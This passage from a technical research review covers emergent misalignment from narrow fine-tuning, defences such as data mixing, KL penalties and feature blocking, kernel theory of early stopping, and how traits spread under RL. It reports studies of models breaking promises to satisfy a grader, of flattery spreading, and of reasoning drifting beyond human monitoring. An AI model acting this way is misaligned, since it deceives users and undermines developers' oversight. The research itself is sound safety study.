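| 5% selected ordinary data | 94% | 102% | 13% |

To select the data, Kaczér and colleagues scored each ordinary example by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted its answer than the aligned model did. They kept the highest-scoring examples but left out refusals, which made the model less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the dataset under test. Scoring takes only about 0.7 GPU-hours, and the resulting set could be used for 100 fine-tuning runs that take 80 GPU-hours in total.

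On the 32-billion-parameter model, selected data removed a smaller share of the misalignment, 87% on average. The KL penalty removed 93% but kept only 37% of the trained behaviour. The evil-assistant prompt removed 80%, much more than on the small model.

Azarbal and colleagues had less favourable results. In their experiments, mixing in aligned data was not enough to prevent misalignment, and weighting that data heavily enough to prevent it harmed performance on the task. The diversity of the data may explain the disagreement. Kaczér's group drew on a large collection covering many domains, and Azarbal's group also got better results when they switched to a more diverse set. The amount of data doesn't explain it, since 5% of Kaczér's 5,400 training examples is 270, close to Azarbal's 300. Azarbal's group also used a stricter test. They counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score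 was below 80 out of 100, while Kaczér's group used a threshold of 30, so a model that had become mildly worse would fail Azarbal's test and pass Kaczér's.

The two groups evaluated different KL penalties. Azarbal's group computed theirs on the aligned examples and Kaczér's group on the harmful ones, so the large loss of trained behaviour in the table is weak evidence about the version that Azarbal's group recommend. Their comparison of KL with mixing is better controlled, because both methods used the same examples.

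Mixing and KL become almost the same method if the original model writes the ordinary answers. The expected loss on such answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = H(\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

and the entropy H(π₀) doesn't depend on the weights being trained. Training on these answers is therefore a KL penalty on the chosen prompts, with the divergence taken in the other direction and estimated from samples. Kaczér and colleagues tried this too. On the larger model trained on insecure code, it reduced general misalignment from 4.2% to zero and incoherent answers from 9.2% to 0.1%, with no loss of the trained behaviour. On medical advice it left 11.4% of general answers misaligned, compared with 35.4% without any defence.

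### Penalties on internal features

Instead of choosing prompts to protect, a developer can choose features inside the model. The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu placed on 20 such features, which they call BLOCK-EM, has this form:

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right]$$

Here z_k is the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and z_k⁰ is its activation in the original model. K⁺ contains the features whose activations rise as a model becomes misaligned, and K⁻ contains those whose activations fall. No other changes are penalized.

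Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features by comparing the original model with one misaligned by bad financial advice. They kept features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most gave only part of the benefit. The features found with financial advice also worked for six other domains. At one penalty strength, penalising them removed 93% of the misalignment on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the trained behaviour fell by 4.1% in relative terms.

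Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested a KL penalty at eight strengths from 0.01 to 1 on the same six domains. For comparable reductions in misalignment, the KL penalty usually weakened the trained behaviour more than BLOCK-EM did. This is expected, because a KL penalty on harmful training answers opposes learning the task, while BLOCK-EM leaves most ways of learning it available. But they used Kaczér's version of the KL penalty, so their experiment doesn't show that blocking features works better than a KL penalty applied to prompts from other domains. BLOCK-EM also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model and a misaligned copy to learn from, and its protection faded over more epochs of training.

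Acting on a trait direction can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model's activations away from the persona direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the finished model's misalignment rate rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one, over three seeds each. Pushing along random directions did not raise it. They attribute the increase to the weights learning to compensate for the push. This fits Kaczér's table, where adding an evil direction during training reduced misalignment, presumably because the weights no longer had to supply it.

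In LoRA training on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment by removing the persona direction from the activations during training and restoring it afterwards. Misalignment in coherent prose was 2.0%, against 5.1% when they removed a random direction, and the model still wrote insecure code at nearly the same rate. This fits their view that the persona is a shortcut for insecure code but not for bad medical advice.

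## Where the theory fails for large models and long training

The stopping formulas assume a fixed kernel, but a real network's kernel changes as its weights move. Premise 2 of the argument holds if fine-tuning changes the kernel so little that a slow direction stays slow. How much the kernel changes depends on how much the model has to learn, the optimizer and the step size.

### When the kernel stays fixed

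Training is in the lazy regime if the weights move so little that the kernel hardly changes. The alternative is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change and the kernel changes with them. The two-layer model of Saxe and colleagues can do either. Its output for one pattern is u = ab, the product of a first-layer and a second-layer weight. With τ = 1, their equations give

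$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$$

where s is the target. This is the equation for a single eigendirection, with a² + b² as the eigenvalue, except that a and b change during training. How much the eigenvalue changes depends on the starting point:

| Starting weights | Output before and after training | Eigenvalue at the start | Eigenvalue at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = b = 10 | 100 to 101 | 200 | 202 |
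| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| a = b = 0.03 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 |

In the top row, training makes only a small change relative to what the weights already do, so the fixed-kernel formula is accurate. In the bottom row, the network has to learn the feature almost from scratch, and the eigenvalue grows 500-fold. If that feature were an unwanted trait, a developer who measured the kernel before fine-tuning would expect the trait to be 95% complete at about t = 1,500. It is actually 5% complete at t = 3.3 and 95% complete at t = 9.2.

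The middle row describes a model that already represents a malicious character but doesn't act on it. For such a model, the starting kernel predicts reasonably well how fast the trait develops. If the model has to build the task skill from nothing, the formula fails for the task instead, and learning the task starts slowly and then speeds up.

Width also makes training lazier. In a wide network, many weights contribute to each change in an output, so each weight moves less. This is why the kernel changed less in the wider networks that Lee and colleagues trained.

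### Kernel tests on language models

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fine-tuning is lazy in practice. In their definition, fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if each step changes the output by roughly the gradient times the change in the weights, and the gradients stay roughly what they were before training.

How well kernel theory describes fine-tuning depends heavily on how the task is posed. To classify film reviews, for example, a developer can attach a new, untrained output layer to the model, or can add a phrase such as "It was" and have the model fill in "great" or "terrible". In experiments on 14 language tasks, a kernel computed from the pretrained model's gradients performed well only with a meaningful prompt of the second kind. When it did, kernel dynamics could often describe the whole fine-tuning run.

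Their theoretical explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into something the model learned in pretraining. They call a task natural if the model's error on it before fine-tuning goes to zero as the network gets wider. The model then has little left to learn, as in the top row of the table.

Insecure code doesn't obviously meet this condition, since the original GPT-4o rarely wrote it. But most tokens in an insecure program also occur in a secure one, so the model may start with large errors on only a few tokens per answer. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a run that violates it could still be lazy.

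These experiments differ considerably from those on emergent misalignment. Malladi and colleagues studied models filling in single words, often after training on a few dozen examples, whereas Betley's models learned to write whole programs from 6,000 examples. More recent work is mixed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* relies on a linear approximation around the pretrained weights, while *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that curvature, which such an approximation omits, steers training into harmful directions. Neither Betley's group nor Schreiber and Goldstein measured whether gradients stayed fixed during their runs, so premise 2 remains an assumption for insecure code.

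### Large steps change the kernel

A training run that appears to be in the lazy regime can leave it if its steps are too large. With a fixed kernel, gradient descent at learning rate η is stable only along directions whose eigenvalue is below 2/η. Along directions with larger eigenvalues, each step overshoots by more than the last and the loss diverges.

Training usually doesn't diverge in real networks. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then oscillates around that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. With squared error, the sharpness is approximately proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so the kernel must be changing for the sharpness to stay near 2/η.

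Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, examined what happens to the eigenvectors at this stage. They measured how well the kernel K lines up with the vector of training targets y:

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\|y\|^2\, \|K\|_F}$$

where ‖K‖_F is the overall size of the kernel matrix. Higher values mean that the target lies more in directions the network learns quickly. They trained networks from the same starting weights to about the same loss, and found that larger learning rates gave higher final alignment. Most of the gain came in short bursts when the sharpness was falling. In a four-layer network learning to tell two classes of images apart, alignment rose by 0.029 over six steps of falling sharpness, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as the sharpness climbed again.

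For a two-layer linear network they give the kernel explicitly. After a short initial phase it is approximately

$$K_t = c_t^2\, X^\top X + v_t v_t^\top$$

where X now holds one training example per column, c_t is the size of the second layer, and c_t v_t is the network's current output on the training set. The left-hand term keeps the original eigendirections and rescales them. The right-hand term adds speed along whatever the network has already learned, and it mixes patterns that were separate eigendirections at the start. A slow trait that shares part of a pattern with the task could therefore speed up once the model has partly learned the task.

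The size of the steps also changes which solution the network reaches. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers to a fixed loss at many learning rates. Below a critical rate, the final weights had nearly the same norm and sharpness as under gradient flow. Above it, higher rates gave flatter solutions with larger weights. The critical rate is about

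$$\eta_c = \frac{2}{s_{\text{flow}}}$$

where s_flow is the greatest sharpness that gradient flow passes through on its way to the chosen loss. Stopping at a higher loss can only lower s_flow or leave it unchanged, so a shorter run tolerates larger steps before it departs from the theory.

The lowest test error often occurred at an intermediate learning rate and never at the smallest norm. This is a problem for the argument that treats early stopping as a penalty on the size of the change in weights. However, these networks started from small random weights, and nobody knows whether distance from a pretrained model is related to test error in the same way.

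Below the critical rate η_c, using a low learning rate should be nearly equivalent to stopping early, because only the training time t matters. Above it, a lower rate could lead to a different solution. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that slower optimization might let a model find a narrower solution in runs where it learns the trait and the task together. The linear theory gives no reason to expect this. Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on financial advice and found no useful effect, which counts against the suggestion for data of that type.

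### Adam removes much of the difference in speed

Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, whose early steps resemble sign descent. Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel for that case. If training is lazy, a step on the example x′ changes the output at x by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, \text{sign}(\chi)\, \langle \nabla f(x),\, \text{sign}(\nabla f(x')) \rangle$$

where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x′. Only the sign of χ counts, so the step doesn't shrink as the error does, as with sign descent in Example C.

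This kernel is not symmetric. Training on x′ can change the output on x by a different amount than training on x would change the output on x′, so the usual decomposition into perpendicular eigendirections does not apply. According to a result by Littwin and Yang, no kernel can describe the later stages of large-batch training with Adam.

Sign descent can even remove the separation that early stopping depends on. If the linear theory's two eigendirections, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.5, each correspond to a single weight with the same distance to travel, gradient flow nearly finishes learning the fast direction when it has barely started on the slow one. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed, so they finish together and no checkpoint has the task without the trait. Directions in a language model mix many weights, so the effect is probably weaker there, but the eigenvalues alone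 no longer determine the order of learning.

Equal step sizes also explain why sign descent uses a second input feature that gradient descent ignores, as Vasudeva and colleagues found. The weaker signal gets steps of the same size as the stronger one, so half of the neurons end up at 45 degrees, with equal weight on both features.

### Model size

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned. Across their 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between parameter count and the gap from the secure-code control was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned from insecure code with both random seeds.

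The correlation of 0.67 is based on only thirteen models. If they were independent draws from some population of models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.89. They are not independent, since several come from the same family, and Schreiber and Goldstein concede that the two largest effects could be driving the result. Size also leaves a lot unexplained. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74 points, while its base version, with the same number of parameters, had a gap of 1.82. GPT-OSS-120B was barely affected, but Qwen3-30B-Base, a quarter of its size, became misaligned with one seed.

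The ranking of models by size also depends on how parameters are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the weights, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token (about 37 billion and 22 billion respectively). If only active weights were counted, both would rank below the 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose learning rates separately for each model, so training settings varied along with size.

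Other groups have found misalignment in much smaller models. Kaczér's group found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code and 20% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical data affected every model they tried, down to one with 4 billion parameters. For code, the apparent threshold may be partly due to the limited sensitivity of their test. If 4% of a model's completions fell from a score of 10 to 0, its average would drop by 0.4 points, which is about the smallest gap they could have detected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

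Evidence on how size affects misalignment within a model family is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which bad medical data made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The same work found no misalignment from insecure code at 32 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Dickson and colleagues in which larger models, across a range of 1 to 32 billion parameters, tended to be less misaligned, though the trend was not significant.

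A larger model may leave a developer with fewer usable checkpoints, because it may learn more from each batch and pick up both the task and the unwanted trait within a few steps. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs on insecure code, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40, so a developer who saves the model only every five steps would have few safe checkpoints to choose from. Saving more often would fix that but require more testing.

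Some of this narrowing is statistical. Suppose the alignment gap grows in proportion to the number of steps and the smallest gap the test can detect is 0.5 points. A 40-step run that ends with a gap of 4 points crosses that threshold at step 5, and one that ends with a gap of 1 point crosses it at step 20, although at every step both runs have reached the same fraction of their final gap.

In the medical runs, larger models ended up worse, but they did not go wrong noticeably sooner. The last safe step was 3 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4 and 2 for the two 8-billion Llama models, and 3 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

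Kernel theory could still hold for large models even though the unwanted behaviour is more severe in them. The theorem of Malladi and colleagues describes networks whose width goes to infinity, so size alone might make the theory more accurate. A large model could have a strong general feature for malice and learn to use it while training stays entirely in the lazy regime.

### Longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

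Large models also tend to have seen more text, which affects how they respond to fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. More pretraining always improved the base model. After instruction tuning, though, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. (The term refers to the length of pretraining, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein use "overtraining" for fine-tuning that goes on too long.)

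The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The public OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run, so they differed in both learning rate and amount of text. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

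A two-layer linear network shows why. Pretraining learns features one at a time in order of strength, σ₁ > σ₂ > …, as in the model of Saxe and colleagues. Let γ be the size of the noise and d the number of inputs and outputs. Once pretraining has added the n-th feature, the loss of the noisy network changes by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

The −σₙ² part is the gain from learning the feature. The other part is new damage, which arises because the network stores each feature as a product of two layers, so the weights in one layer multiply the noise in the other. Before the network learns a feature, those weights are near zero and the noise has little effect. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 2 can lower the noisy loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Once the network is learning features this weak, more pretraining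 makes the noisy model worse.

In the same network, fine-tuning on a different task changes only the features learned in pretraining, and each feature adds roughly the square of the change in its strength to the pretraining loss. If the new task differs enough from the old one, longer pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned model worse at the pretraining task. A penalty on distance from the pretrained network delays this, but the model then learns the new task less well.

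The same step size and number of steps can therefore affect a model more if it was pretrained on more text. A stopping step that worked for one model may come too late for a successor pretrained for longer. However, this experiment measured lost abilities, and a new disposition need not follow the same pattern.

### When the error falls twice

People who use early stopping usually assume that error on new examples falls to a minimum and then rises. In epoch-wise double descent, the error falls, rises and falls again, so the first minimum may not be the lowest.

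The risk formula of Ali and colleagues already allows this with a fixed kernel. Suppose a group of fast directions has eigenvalue 10 and a slow direction has eigenvalue 0.1. Each contributes an error of 1 before training and an error of 0.5 from absorbed noise once fully fitted.

| Training time | Total error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.11 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.41 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1.00 |

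The error rises after t = 0.11 because the model is fitting noise in the fast directions, then falls because it is learning the true pattern in the slow direction. Stopping at the first increase gives a model with an error of 1.31, but the best model takes about a hundred times as long to reach. Nakkiran and colleagues reported curves of this shape for large image classifiers in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong.

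Grokking is a more extreme delay. Power and colleagues, who named it in *Grokking* (2022), trained small networks on arithmetic problems such as division modulo a prime number. In their best-known run, the network fitted its training examples within about 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do equally well on new ones. Stopping when the training error levelled off would have produced a model that had only memorised the answers.

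Betley's group compared emergent misalignment to grokking, since in both a general behaviour appears after the model has mostly learned its training examples. The comparison is loose because a network that groks trains on the same few examples thousands of times, while a model fine-tuned on insecure code usually trains on each example once. In both cases, though, training loss can be nearly flat while behaviour on other inputs is still changing.

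A second fall in unwanted traits would mean that a misaligned checkpoint could improve with further training. This happened in the earlier example with a common feature and a code feature, but only because the training data distinguished the two features. Drake and Eberstadt's runs at different ranks and learning rates suggest a similar decline, but no published series of checkpoints shows a language model becoming broadly misaligned and then recovering as it trains on the same narrow data.

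### Reinforcement learning

So far the training examples have stayed fixed. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The data changes as the model changes, so there is no fixed set of targets for the kernel formula's predictions to approach.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how traits spread in this setting with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one update multiplies that answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

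$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where the covariance is over the model's answers before the update. The trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to gain probability, whether or not the grader rewards the trait itself. This is the Price equation. A further term appears if s can change for a given answer, as when it measures activity inside the network.

For example, suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.08 and of the rest by 0.98. Flattery rises by 1.6 percentage points. If the ratio of the two factors stays the same, the log-odds of flattery grow by a constant amount per update, so flattery takes about 24 updates to go from 0.1% of answers to 1%, 25 more to reach 10%, and 23 more to reach half. A developer testing the model's behaviour would see almost no flattery for the first third of that run.

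Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured how much a wrong hint swayed the model's choice. Over 100 updates, the sum of the estimated covariances closely followed the measured change in the hint's influence.

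That agreement is expected, because the equation is an identity and has to hold if the sampling is good enough. Computing ω requires the model from after the update, so a developer can use the equation to see which updates spread a trait, but not to decide in advance when to stop.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, from RL aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model does what its grader rewards or what its developers want, which normally look the same. To tell these apart, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

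They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations of neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between evaluations. When the documents set users against developers, or either group against a fictional EU law, the gap changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply act more readily on whatever they learned from the documents.

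The result comes from one company's model and may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not replicate the effect. The two models differ in size, amount of RL and training tasks, any of which could explain the different results.

Training on a wide variety of tasks may favour a general strategy of seeking reward over tricks that work in only one task. Suppose a model trains on 100 environments in turn. A trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in one update out of 100, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. The general strategy can therefore overtake the tricks even if it starts out far rarer. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, presents a toy model of this kind in which more diverse RL makes reward-seeking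 more likely. The rarer the strategy is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to overtake the tricks.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a general framework for measuring how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. Such measurements could test arguments like the one about task variety, most of which have so far been qualitative. If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, premise 3 is doubtful for RL, because nearly every update would reinforce the broad trait, while each narrow skill would improve only in its own environment.

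The weights may follow a simpler path than all this suggests. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports, for eight models and seven RL algorithms, that a single direction in each weight update accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning, and that the update grows almost linearly along it. Extrapolating from a short early part of training kept more than 96% of the final performance. If unwanted traits lay along the same line, an earlier checkpoint would be much like the final model with its changes scaled down, as in Example A, and stopping early would do little to separate those traits from the reasoning gains. However, these results are for reasoning scores, and the small remainder of the update could affect traits even if it hardly affects reasoning.

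### What stopping early costs

A model learning to write insecure code picks up most of the skill within a few dozen steps, so stopping early sacrifices little of it. More is lost when a capability develops over a long RL run.

*Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes two ways RL improves reasoning. Training can teach a model which of its existing strategies suits which problem, which brings rapid gains, or it can improve the strategies themselves. In experiments with models that had learned a mixture of reasoning patterns, easy problems produced only the rapid gains, and the strategies improved only when training included harder problems of six to nine steps. A developer who stops after the rapid gains would keep the better choice of strategy but miss much of the improvement in the strategies.

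The unwanted change may also be tied to the new abilities that long training is meant to produce. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied RL with automatically checkable answers, during which models' written reasoning can drift into strange and seemingly meaningless language that is harder for people to monitor. The drift appeared when a model was learning to solve new kinds of problem, but not when training only drew out abilities the base model already had. Koller also proved that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. No stopping rule can therefore limit this drift and keep the full benefit of training, because stopping early gives up some of the new abilities.
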